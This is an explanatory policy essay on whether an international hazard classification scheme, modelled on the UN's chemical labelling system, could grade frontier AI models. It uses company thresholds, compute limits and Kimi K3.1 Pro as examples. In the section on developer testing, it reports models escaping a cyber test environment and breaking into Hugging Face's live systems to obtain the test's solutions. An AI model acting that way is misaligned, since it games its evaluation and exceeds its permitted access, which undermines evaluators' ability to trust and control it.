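# Could an International Hazard Classification Scheme Work for AI Models?

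## How chemicals and dangerous goods are classified, and why the idea has been proposed for AI

An international hazard classification scheme is a set of rules that countries share for sorting dangerous things, first by the kind of harm they can do and then by its severity. The United Nations maintains two such schemes, one for transporting dangerous goods and one for labelling chemicals. Some researchers and policy advocates now want a similar scheme for artificial intelligence, with danger levels that would mean the same thing regardless of who built a model or where it was used.

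The chemical systems are easiest to see in the markings on a drum of solvent crossing a border. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) includes specimen labels for a 200-litre drum of an invented flammable liquid, "2-methyl flammaline". One part shows a red diamond with a flame and the number 3, next to a UN number, the four-digit code that identifies a substance in transport (paint is UN 1263). The other part gives the product's name, a signal word such as "Danger", statements of the liquid's hazards, precautions and the supplier's name.

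The diamond is for drivers and emergency crews. After an accident, a driver has to do much the same things whatever is in the drum, such as alerting the authorities and keeping the shipping papers where others can find them. Firefighters have to recognise the danger from a distance and are trained on symbols and codes. The text is for the worker who opens the drum at its destination, is exposed to the fumes and needs to know which gloves to wear. That worker can also consult a safety data sheet, a longer document that describes a chemical's hazards and handling for professional users.

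Sometimes the two audiences need different information about the same product. Another example shows a box of bottles containing "Blahzene solution", a skin and eye irritant. The box needs no transport label, but each bottle needs a GHS label because anyone who opens it could be exposed to the irritant.

### Two systems and one committee

The transport rules are the older of the two. The UN publishes them as recommendations, the UN Model Regulations, and the binding codes for sea, air, road and rail copy them. They sort goods into nine classes:

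1. Explosives
2. Gases
3. Flammable liquids
4. Flammable solids, and materials that ignite by themselves or give off flammable gas in water
5. Oxidisers and organic peroxides
6. Toxic and infectious substances
7. Radioactive material
8. Corrosives
9. Everything else that is dangerous to carry, lithium batteries included

The shipper also assigns many of these goods a packing group (I, II or III), which indicates how dangerous they are and determines how strong their packaging must be.

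The GHS covers all hazardous chemicals, whether on farms, in factories, in shops or on the road. It has seventeen chapters on physical hazards such as explosion and fire, ten on health hazards such as poisoning and cancer, and two on environmental hazards (harm to aquatic life and to the ozone layer). Each kind of hazard is called a hazard class. Most classes are divided into categories of severity, with Category 1 normally the most severe. In many classes, numerical thresholds separate the categories.

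The systems overlap heavily because the GHS took most of its physical criteria from the transport rules. They differ because they deal with different kinds of exposure. The transport rules do not cover cancer and other slow harms, since a driver is unlikely to spend years breathing the contents of a closed drum. The GHS has no chapter on radioactive or infectious material.

One UN committee oversees both systems. In resolution 1999/65, of 26 October 1999, the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) reorganised its committee of experts on dangerous-goods transport to cover chemical labelling as well. Two sub-committees, one for each system, do the technical work. The parent committee sets strategy and formally endorses their recommendations, and ECOSOC did not expect it to reopen their technical decisions. The committees work in two-year cycles, and each cycle produces a revised edition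 of the GHS.

### Why countries wanted one chemical system

Before the GHS, an exporter could have to label the same chemical as flammable or cancer-causing in one country but not in another. Large companies employed experts to track the differences and write the labels. Small companies might stay out of foreign trade altogether, according to UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from the UN's training institute. Many countries had no system at all.

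The political push came from the 1992 UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro (the Earth Summit). Its action plan, Agenda 21, called for a harmonised classification and labelling system "if feasible, by the year 2000". The drafters finished in 2001, the expert committee approved the text in December 2002, and the UN published it in 2003, three years after the target date.

The drafters had plenty of existing work to start from. They treated four systems as the major ones: the American rules for workplaces, consumers and pesticides, the Canadian rules for the same three, the European Union's directives, and the UN Model Regulations. Three organisations divided the drafting. The UN's transport experts covered physical hazards. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that already ran a programme of chemical test guidelines, covered health and environmental hazards, and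 the International Labour Organization covered labels and data sheets.

The group that coordinated the harmonisation included governments, industry and workers, and it worked by consensus. It agreed early that harmonisation would not lower anyone's level of protection, that regulators would accept valid existing test data, and that all existing systems would have to change. The last principle probably made agreement easier, since no country had to adopt a rival's rules wholesale. The GHS is still voluntary. A country gives it legal force by writing it into national law, and may leave out some hazard classes but may not change the criteria for those it adopts.

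An AI scheme would have much less to build on. The chemical negotiators were merging laws that inspectors had enforced for years, whereas the closest equivalents for AI are mostly individual companies' safety policies.

### Hazard and risk

The whole chemical approach depends on one distinction. Hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm, whatever the chance that it will. Risk takes account of the likelihood and severity of the harm once people are exposed. The United Nations gives the relation as a formula:

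hazard × exposure = risk

If either factor is close to zero, so is the risk. Solvent in a sealed drum is as flammable as solvent in an open tray, but it is far less likely to burn anyone.

Medicines show how much hazard and risk can differ for the same substance. A worker who handles a drug in the factory gets information about its hazards, as with any other chemical. The patient gets a package insert about the risks that a drug regulator has already judged acceptable at the prescribed dose.

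The GHS is deliberately limited to hazard. Its text is "not intended to harmonize risk assessment procedures or risk management decisions", and it leaves those to each country's competent authorities, the national bodies with the power to apply the system. For instance, each country decides how much solvent vapour a worker may breathe. This limit is probably a large part of why countries could agree on the system, because governments that accept different amounts of risk can still agree on the temperature at which a liquid's vapour catches fire.

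The distinction between hazard and risk is not always clear, even for chemicals. Packaging changes how explosives behave, so the GHS puts an explosive in Category 2 when it is packed for transport and in Category 1 once it is removed from its primary packaging for any purpose other than use. For consumer products, a GHS annex describes labelling based on likelihood of injury, which some countries prefer. The explosives case is relevant to AI because much of the argument about AI models concerns what surrounds the model, such as its safeguards.

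### Frontier models and how developers test them

The proposals for AI concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes these models from conventional tools by their ability to serve many purposes. The same model can draft a contract and look for security holes. A model consists of a very large set of trained numbers, called weights. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but anyone can download, copy and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The EU sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models by the amount of computation used in training. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) notes that the threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations,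 which are basic arithmetic steps. This threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine, but it is no substitute for finding out what they can do.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here in dangerous domains such as weapons biology or hacking. One of the better-known cyber tests places AI agents in a mock corporate network and records how far they get through a 32-step attack. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Results also go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber task models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Unlike chemicals, models can also interfere with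 their own testing. The primer says OpenAI found that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had escaped the closed test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's solutions.

Developers use the results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that triggers stronger protection. METR, an independent evaluator, found thresholds of this kind in nine of twelve company safety policies in 2025. OpenAI has two for each domain, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces their wording. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop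 a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human when connected to laboratory equipment. This structure resembles a chemical hazard class with two categories, although "meaningful" is less precise than chemists would probably want.

Safeguards limit harm from a capability without removing it. They include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, and protecting the weights from theft. They are comparable to the steel drum that holds a dangerous chemical. Transport officials know how to test a drum, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that for AI there is "no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards are effective", or to compare them between models.

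### Who wants common levels, and what for

Each developer currently grades its own models on its own scale. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models refuse dangerous biology questions, lists some of the results as of July 2026. After assessing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic applied safeguards equivalent to its "ASL-3" level. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for biology and chemistry and also for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its "Critical Capability Level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but still took precautions. An outsider cannot tell from these results which of the three models would most help someone trying to poison people. The ratings may all be correct, and because they describe different models, the problem differs somewhat from the old one in chemicals, where one substance could carry two contradictory labels.

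Cybersecurity comes closer to that. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' wording. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an entire attack on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same capability could therefore put a model at OpenAI's High level but below Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold; an earlier version had described the danger but put off setting one.

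Anterola and colleagues think this does harm in two ways. Companies often rely on private tests, so third parties cannot verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. And if one company adopts a weaker trigger, its rivals come under pressure to match it, while all of them still claim similar safety commitments. They propose a common minimum, measured in a shared way, which any company could exceed. The companies partly concede the second point. Google DeepMind has written that its framework will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account when it assesses its own risk. But a shared scale would not be enough to stop companies from weakening their triggers to match rivals. Anterola and colleagues accept that enforcing their minimum would need an oversight body with audit powers, which they treat as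 a later step.

Others have proposed parts of such a scheme. AIGI (2025), the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, held a meeting on risk tiers and afterwards called for enough standardisation for governments to "understand the overall risk landscape". An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), says there is "no common measuring stick" and would have federal agencies set AI hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biosafety laboratories. The British committee's report of November 2026 lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI, and the first is the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks". That goes further than the GHS, whose negotiators left each country to decide what risk is acceptable. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, asks for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release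 and for countries to align their testing. A hazard scale would need aligned tests, but a country could have them without adopting the scale.

Saving exporters money was one motive for creating a single chemical classification system, but that motive is mostly missing for AI. Chemical exporters had to pay for additional labels because countries classified chemicals differently. AI developers do not yet need a different danger rating in each country where they sell. The case for common AI levels therefore rests mainly on safety and on what governments need to know, and much less on trade.

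### Tiers of capability and tiers of use

People often mean different things by AI risk tiers. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A small program that ranks job applicants can therefore count as high-risk even though it could not help anyone build a weapon, while a frontier model with expert knowledge of virology does not when an office worker uses it to summarise minutes. The Act covers powerful models separately, through the computation threshold. China's five-tier risk classification also appears to grade applications, since AI applications for designing pathogens belong in its "major" or "especially major" tier, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*.

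A capability tier grades the model itself by severity within one hazard class, such as help with cyberattacks, so it corresponds to a GHS category. Some specialists doubt that grading the model alone is enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) assigns tiers to biological AI based on what a system can do, how accessible it is and how bad the consequences could be, on the grounds that the same capability can belong in different tiers in different settings. It rates the design of genetic circuits, which could in principle give cells harmful functions, as only "moderate" because such designs need a lot of further integration to become dangerous. Participants at AIGI's meeting similarly thought that tiers should reflect users' abilities and the setting in which they work, and that capability tests alone will not show this.

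As a claim about risk this is plainly right. AI risk even has an ingredient that the chemical formula lacks, because in cases of misuse somebody has to want to do the harm. FAS and FLI's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from two American organisations that work on catastrophic risks, accordingly treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Anterola and colleagues turn a similar idea into arithmetic. For each route of attack, they write

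expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm done by each success. They work this out with AI and without it, take the difference, and add up the differences over all routes. They then multiply the total by a number, *s*, for the way the developer releases the model. It is 1 for a service open to the public and less than 1 if the developer vets its users. For open weights it can exceed 1, since anyone can retrain the model and strip out its protections. So *s* does roughly the job that exposure does for chemicals. The values they put on these quantities for cyberattacks are, by their own account, illustrative. For biology they judged the evidence too thin to support a number.

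A scheme modelled on the GHS would leave out most of this calculation. It would grade what a model can do, and national authorities would choose the release conditions and decide how much expected harm is too much. Two models with the same capability would get the same tier even if one was kept on a guarded server and the other was free to download, just as an acid keeps its classification when it is locked in a cupboard. The advantage is that governments could agree on the tier without first agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the scheme assumes that a model's capability is somewhat like an acid's strength, stable enough for two laboratories to get the same result, and it could fail if that assumption is wrong.

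Anyone who tried to build such a scheme would have to make a series of decisions, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. What to classify: the model, the system that a company builds on it, or the use that somebody makes of it.
2. Which hazard classes to have, and where one tier ends and the next begins.
3. Which tests to use, so that different laboratories reach the same tier.
4. Who assigns the tier, and who checks it.
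5. How to label a model so that its users understand the hazard.
6. What each tier requires of the people who build, store, release or use the model.
7. How to get one country to recognise a classification made in another.
8. How to keep the classes and tiers up to date as models change.

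## Deciding what is classified: the model, the system built on it, or its use

Acetone burns just as readily wherever it is made, whoever owns it and whatever they plan to do with it. A chemical substance can therefore keep its classification through every sale. The United Nations defines a substance as a chemical element or compound, together with any impurities from its production and any additive that keeps it stable. Its hazards come mainly from its intrinsic properties, such as its capacity to burn, explode, corrode or interfere with normal biological processes. The designer of an AI scheme has to find something that can keep a classification in the same way, and the candidates range from a file of weights to a service with millions of users.

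### Where the chemical unit is uncertain

The GHS classifies substances "principally" by their intrinsic properties, which leaves some flexibility over physical form. A footnote allows for other factors, such as pressure, temperature and the flammable gas that some substances release on contact with water. Sodium stored in oil releases no gas, but the GHS still counts substances like it as hazardous, which seems sensible because they could easily get wet. However, classifiers need not classify a substance if conclusive tests show that living things cannot absorb it, a question that comes up with some metals and polymers.

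Most products are mixtures, such as paints and cleaning fluids, and nobody could test them all for every hazard. Under the GHS, classifiers therefore start with test data for the whole mixture, if they have it. If not, they see whether "bridging principles" let them use the result from a similar, tested mixture. For example, a manufacturer can normally assume that a new batch of a product is as toxic as the batch it tested. If neither method works, classifiers estimate the mixture's health and environmental hazards from its ingredients. They usually go straight to the ingredients for cancer, genetic mutations and harm to reproduction, because reliable data on whole mixtures rarely exist.

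For acute poisoning, the estimate is a formula:

100 / *ATE*(mixture) = sum over ingredients of *C* / *ATE*

*C* is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture. *ATE*, the acute toxicity estimate, is roughly the dose that kills half the test animals, so a lower number means a stronger poison. Suppose a product is 10% poison and 90% water, and the poison has an *ATE* of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight when swallowed. The sum is 10/50, or 0.2, and dividing 100 by 0.2 gives the product an *ATE* of 500. The pure poison belongs in Category 2 and the product in Category 4.

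This arithmetic works only if the ingredients do not interact. Classifiers must consider anything they know about ingredients strengthening each other's effects. They may move a mixture to a less severe category because one ingredient counteracts another, but only with enough data to support the change. If the ingredients react during manufacture to form a new product, the manufacturer must evaluate that product from the beginning.

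### The titanium dioxide case

A long European dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, toys and medicines, turned partly on what "intrinsic" means. In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed classifying it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, and the European Commission put that into law. The classification covered only powder in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres across or smaller, as the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022) records. A note explained that the hazard arises when people inhale so much dust that their lungs can no longer clear it properly.

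Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued, and in November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification on two grounds. First, the committee had to check that the main scientific study had not simply overloaded the lungs with dust, and it did this using the density of single particles. But the particles tend to clump, and clumps are less dense and take up more room in the lung. Second, the law allows a cancer classification only for a substance with the intrinsic property of causing cancer. According to *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges read "intrinsic" literally, as "properties which a substance has in and of itself". The pigment did not meet that definition because the danger depended on the particles' size, form and quantity, and appeared only in overloaded lungs.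 The committee itself had called the hazard "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Tamara Ćapeta, the advocate general advising the higher court, recommended the opposite reading. Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that she would have let "intrinsic" cover hazards that come from a substance's form, physical state or use. There is a good argument for her view, because how much dust somebody inhales is a matter of exposure, which a hazard classification is supposed to leave out. But many other poorly soluble dusts have the same effect on the lungs, so the hazard may belong to fine dust in general rather than to titanium dioxide.

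The Court of Justice ended the case on 1 August 2025 without choosing between these readings. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the lower court had overstepped by deciding for itself which density was appropriate. The Court of Justice still upheld the annulment because the risk committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study. The judges saw no need to rule on intrinsic properties, since the lower court had discussed them only "for the sake of completeness". Fieldfisher called the result a significant win for industry, while the campaign group foodwatch called it contradictory and warned that it could invite more challenges to hazard classifications.

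The legal question is therefore still open for chemicals, and it would come up much more often for AI. A model can break into a network only when somebody runs it, connects it to tools and gives it a target. A company that disliked its model's tier could argue, as the pigment makers did, that the danger comes from the conditions and not from the product itself.

### Five candidates, and one model as an example

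A scheme for AI could classify a model's base weights, the released model with its safeguards, the model combined with tools and agent software, a version that someone else has trained further, or a deployed service. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is useful for comparing these options because Moonshot deliberately changed how dangerous the model was before publishing it.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3,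 had scored 33%. Moonshot put the new model's weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Base weights are what a developer has after the first and usually longest stage of training, before it teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which used substantially more computing than before. If so, the same base produced one model that scored 33% and another that scored 81%, even with the hacking material taken out, and a tier based on K3's score would have badly understated what others could make from its base. The difference also shows how much further training can change a dangerous capability, although it comes from one test and the company's own figures.

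The released model with its safeguards is closer to what people use. But for open weights, the safeguards may not last. Forkast points out that users can quickly remove them and run copies offline, where nobody can monitor them. Moonshot's removal of data is harder to get around than training a model to refuse, because a user cannot restore missing knowledge just by rewording a request. A closed model's safeguards can hold for as long as its developer controls the servers. The chemical rule about ingredients that counteract each other would be a reasonable starting point. Under a similar rule for AI, a safeguard would lower a model's tier only if the developer had good evidence that it works and that users cannot remove it.

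Agent software lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was more consistent than an open-weight model it had tested before at keeping track of an attack over long sessions, reading the output of its tools correctly and recovering from failed approaches. A model that can only write text would need a person to do much of this. Even with these tools, K3 sometimes did relevant work on finding vulnerabilities but never turned it into a proven attack in those runs.

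More computing at run time can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5% of its attempts and an attacker lets it try 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The attacker does not need to know in advance which attempt will work, since a computer can test each one on a copy of the target. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts would usually help less than if they were independent. Still, a model that fails 19 times in 20 could be nearly useless to someone with a small budget but dangerous to someone who can pay for many attempts.

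Derivatives are the hardest to track. Fortune (2026) reports that before K3, the coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and the AI company Thinking Machines had used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Training on another model's output can pass on some of its abilities without copying its weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence for K3 lets people modify the model and distribute the result, though some businesses that host it need a separate agreement. Someone with a good collection of hacking material could try to train back into K3.1 Pro what Moonshot left out. They might recover the missing 9.5 points, and there is no reason to think that 90.5% is the ceiling. In chemical terms, further training is more like a reaction than a mixture, so the result needs a new evaluation. But a student who has never heard of the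 scheme could retrain a model, whereas a chemical reaction on a commercial scale takes a factory.

A deployed service includes the model, its tools, its filters, its users and the people who watch over it. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps before it published the weights, so by November there could be many services built on the same model. A hospital might run a copy that can only summarise letters, while a criminal group runs one with every restriction removed. In guidance summarised by TechInformed, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to settle, before they connect such a system to real data, who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it. These questions are about the operator. Classifying services would mostly mean judging risk, which the GHS leaves to national authorities. It would also be hard to administer. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*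 (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) found that organisations often cannot list the AI systems they develop or use.

### Whether any of them has a stable hazard

A model's weights are easier to identify exactly than any chemical, because every copy of a published file is identical, with no impurities, and a computer can confirm this in minutes. But an exact match is too strict a test to be much use on its own. Someone who compresses the file to run on cheaper machines has technically made a different object, though it may behave almost exactly like the original.

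However, a model file's abilities can change even when the file does not. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from a Beijing-based organisation, describes progress as shifting from stronger models to stronger combinations of models, tools and environments. It counts agents and multi-agent systems as frontier AI alongside models, and it expects the boundary of the frontier to move as tools and permissions change. Mökander and colleagues suggest that a good classification should be fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. Base weights are stable, but they are a poor guide to the deployed services people encounter, which can change whenever an operator edits a setting.

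The most workable compromise is probably to classify the released weights, tested with the safeguards off and with a fixed set of ordinary tools and a fixed computing budget. Testers would treat a command line and a web browser much as the GHS treats water when it classifies chemicals that react with it. These tools are not part of the model, but they are so common that a hazard requiring nothing else could reasonably count as the model's own. Writing these conditions into the definition would also leave less room for legal dispute than the word "intrinsic" did.

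The hazard measured this way depends partly on the test, but the same is true of solvents. A liquid usually gives off enough vapour to ignite at a lower temperature in a closed cup than in an open one, so chemists specify the cup. The more serious difference is that a model, unlike a solvent, can become more dangerous when somebody writes better agent software. Its tier would therefore hold only until ordinary tools had clearly improved.

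This compromise still needs rules for whatever people build on the weights. A derivative could inherit its parent's tier by default, much as under a bridging principle, and its maker would have to test it only when claiming a lower tier or after adding training in a dangerous field. The European Commission has tried a simpler rule for when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. Its July 2025 guidelines suggest applying those duties when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. That keeps small businesses out of the rules, but it would also miss a narrow round of training on hacking data that uses little computing, which is the kind of change that is most important for a hazard scheme to catch.

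Systems with unusual equipment would need their own classification. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology already covers a model that can complete an engineering cycle when connected to laboratory equipment, but few people who download a model have a robotic laboratory. AI has no counterpart to the toxicity formula for calculating such a system's hazard from its parts, so someone has to test the whole system.

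### Training compute as a way in

Testing every model for every hazard would be impossible, so a scheme needs a cheap way to decide which models to look at. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is one such way. Developers can estimate a model's total before they start. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters in use at each step and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the line.

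Similarly, under the EU's registration law for chemicals, a company's duties begin at one tonne of a substance a year, and regulators ask for more data as the tonnage rises. Tonnage is easy to count and directs effort to the substances people are most likely to encounter, though it doesn't measure how toxic they are.

Compute is probably a better clue to hazard than tonnage, but it has become less reliable. According to The Decoder, Moonshot says K3's design yields 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute as before. If that is right, a model that used to need 10²⁵ operations would now need about 4 × 10²⁴ and would fall below the threshold. American export controls encouraged such efficiency gains, since Chinese companies could not get the most advanced chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale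 up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency. A regulator can lower the threshold, but it would have to keep doing so, and each cut would bring in more models that are harmless.

Another objection is that compute measures a model's general strength, not any particular hazard. The Decoder notes that K3 came close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks, while an independent British test found it far behind them at cyberattacks. About three months later, its successor scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test. Outside estimates of K3's cyber ability were also uncertain. The American standards agency NIST based its estimate on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. If compute only decides which models get tested, a false alarm matters little because it leads to one unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous specialised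 model is more serious. A small model trained on genetic sequences might be useful for designing a pathogen even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A second criterion for inclusion, based on what is in the training data, would catch some of these models.

The AI Act already allows for part of this. Its threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can include a model that falls below the threshold. The compute count is also supposed to include later training, which would cover the kind of work that separates K3.1 Pro from K3. It does not include compute used at run time, and there is no obvious way to add it, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot know how long other people will run it. The World Internet Conference's report avoids fixed compute thresholds and defines frontier AI by capability.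 That is more accurate, but it still requires the expensive step of finding out what a model can do. A compute threshold works reasonably well for choosing which models to test, but falling below it is a poor reason to exempt a model.

### Designing around the boundaries

Any boundary also changes what developers build. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies learn to design systems around regulatory categories, which makes their products better at compliance but not necessarily safer. A company might split a high-risk system into modules or rebrand it, and a model that looks low-risk alone may do harm as part of a larger decision process. Paz is writing about risk categories in general and thinks finer ones would not help, because risk comes from how a whole system of companies, users and rules behaves. The paper offers no measured cases, so it is better evidence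 that these tactics are possible than that they are common.

Each option could leave a loophole. If a scheme classified services, a company could publish its weights and let others run the service. If it classified models without tools, the company could sell the agent software separately. Under a strict compute threshold, a developer could avoid classification by stopping training just below the threshold and using the saved compute at run time. China's draft export controls of October 2026 may have a similar gap. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. A general coding model might be able to do both, but its maker would presumably not describe it as a tool for either purpose.

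But designing around a boundary can also be what regulators want. A pigment maker who sold coarser grains to escape the cancer label would have put less fine dust into the air. Moonshot removed hacking data to stay within a limit it had set for itself, and this made the model less capable of attacks than it would have been. However, that limit can rise whenever somebody else's model gets better at hacking, because Moonshot said only that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro met that standard with a score well over twice its predecessor's. A tier with fixed criteria would not rise in this way, and testing every model with the same ordinary tools would remove the advantage of selling the tools separately.

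## Defining the classes and the tiers

Testing a model produces scores and descriptions of what it managed to do, and a classification scheme needs criteria for turning those results into a tier. For many chemical hazards, the criterion is a published number. The AI schemes now in use rely mostly on words such as "meaningful" and "severe", which different companies use to mean different things.

### How the GHS builds a hazard class

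For each hazard class, the United Nations defines the hazard, sets criteria for each category and provides a "decision logic", a flow chart of questions that leads from the data to a category. The criteria for poisoning by mouth use the LD50, the single dose that kills half of a group of test animals, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The transport rules use the same measure to assign packing groups.

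| LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | GHS category | Packing group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | 1 | I |
| Over 5, up to 50 | 2 | II |
| Over 50, up to 300 | 3 | III |
| Over 300, up to 2,000 | 4 | Not a transport poison |
| Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 5 | Not a transport poison |

A chemical with an LD50 of 45 mg/kg is in Category 2 under workplace rules and packing group II under transport rules. If people are as sensitive as rats, the equivalent dose for a 70-kilogram adult is about 3 grams. A chemical with an LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg is in Category 4 under workplace rules but isn't classed as a poison for transport. The equivalent dose is 70 grams. A driver is unlikely to swallow that much after a spill, but a factory worker may handle the open product every day.

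So the two systems can differ in what they regulate while using the same toxicity ratings. AI authorities could do the same. An export office might control only models in the top tier, and a health ministry might set conditions for models in the top two, with both using the same scale.

The cut-offs are partly a matter of convention. The effect on rats doesn't change abruptly at 300 mg/kg, and before the GHS the European Union used cut-offs of 25, 200 and 2,000 mg/kg. The numbers are useful mainly because every country that adopts a category has to use the same ones.

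Classifying a flammable liquid requires measuring its flash point (the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite) and the temperature at which it starts to boil.

| Category | Flash point | Initial boiling point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 23 °C | 35 °C or lower |
| 2 | Below 23 °C | Above 35 °C |
| 3 | 23 °C to 60 °C | Any |
| 4 | Above 60 °C, up to 93 °C | Any |

The flow chart starts with the least flammable liquids and excludes any with a flash point above 93 °C from the class. Liquids with a flash point above 60 °C and up to 93 °C go into Category 4, and those between 23 °C and 60 °C go into Category 3. Below 23 °C, the category depends on whether the boiling point is above 35 °C. Acetone boils at 56 °C and belongs in Category 2, while diethyl ether boils just below 35 °C and belongs in Category 1. A technician can classify a liquid this way without knowing what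 it is for or judging how dangerous it is.

The category numbers can only be compared within one class, and the United Nations warns against using them to compare hazards more generally. A Category 2 poison carries the statement "Fatal if swallowed", but a chemical in Category 2 for skin damage carries only "Causes skin irritation". Similarly, an AI model in the second tier for cyberattacks would not necessarily be as dangerous as one in the second tier for biological weapons.

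### Classes that need expert judgement

Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, identified mostly from evidence in people. Category 1B is for presumed carcinogens, identified mostly from evidence in animals, and Category 2 is for suspected ones, where the evidence is weaker. No single measurement shows that a chemical causes cancer, so assessors consider how good the studies are, whether tumours appear in several organs and in both sexes, and whether the doses were so high that general poisoning could explain the result. Competent experts can disagree about these points, as the French agency and the European risk committee did over titanium dioxide.

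These categories rank chemicals by how certain experts are that they cause cancer, and indicate little about how potent they are. A weak carcinogen with good evidence from human studies can be in a higher category than a strong one that researchers have barely studied.

Most AI thresholds work more like the cancer class than the flash point. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes the decision about whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that it has. The process can take weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached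 the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests. Astra was the first model the company had put at that level.

However, doubt has opposite effects in the two fields. Weak evidence puts a chemical in a lower cancer category or leaves it unclassified. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That is sensible for a company deciding how careful to be, but it means that a "High" rating can describe either a model that has demonstrated the ability or one for which OpenAI could not rule it out. Anthropic (2026) had a similar difficulty in February, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments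 than it would like.

An international scheme should probably record which kind of evidence supports a tier, as the letters A and B do for carcinogens. Otherwise two laboratories could report the same tier, one for a model that had built a working exploit and the other for a model that nobody had tested thoroughly.

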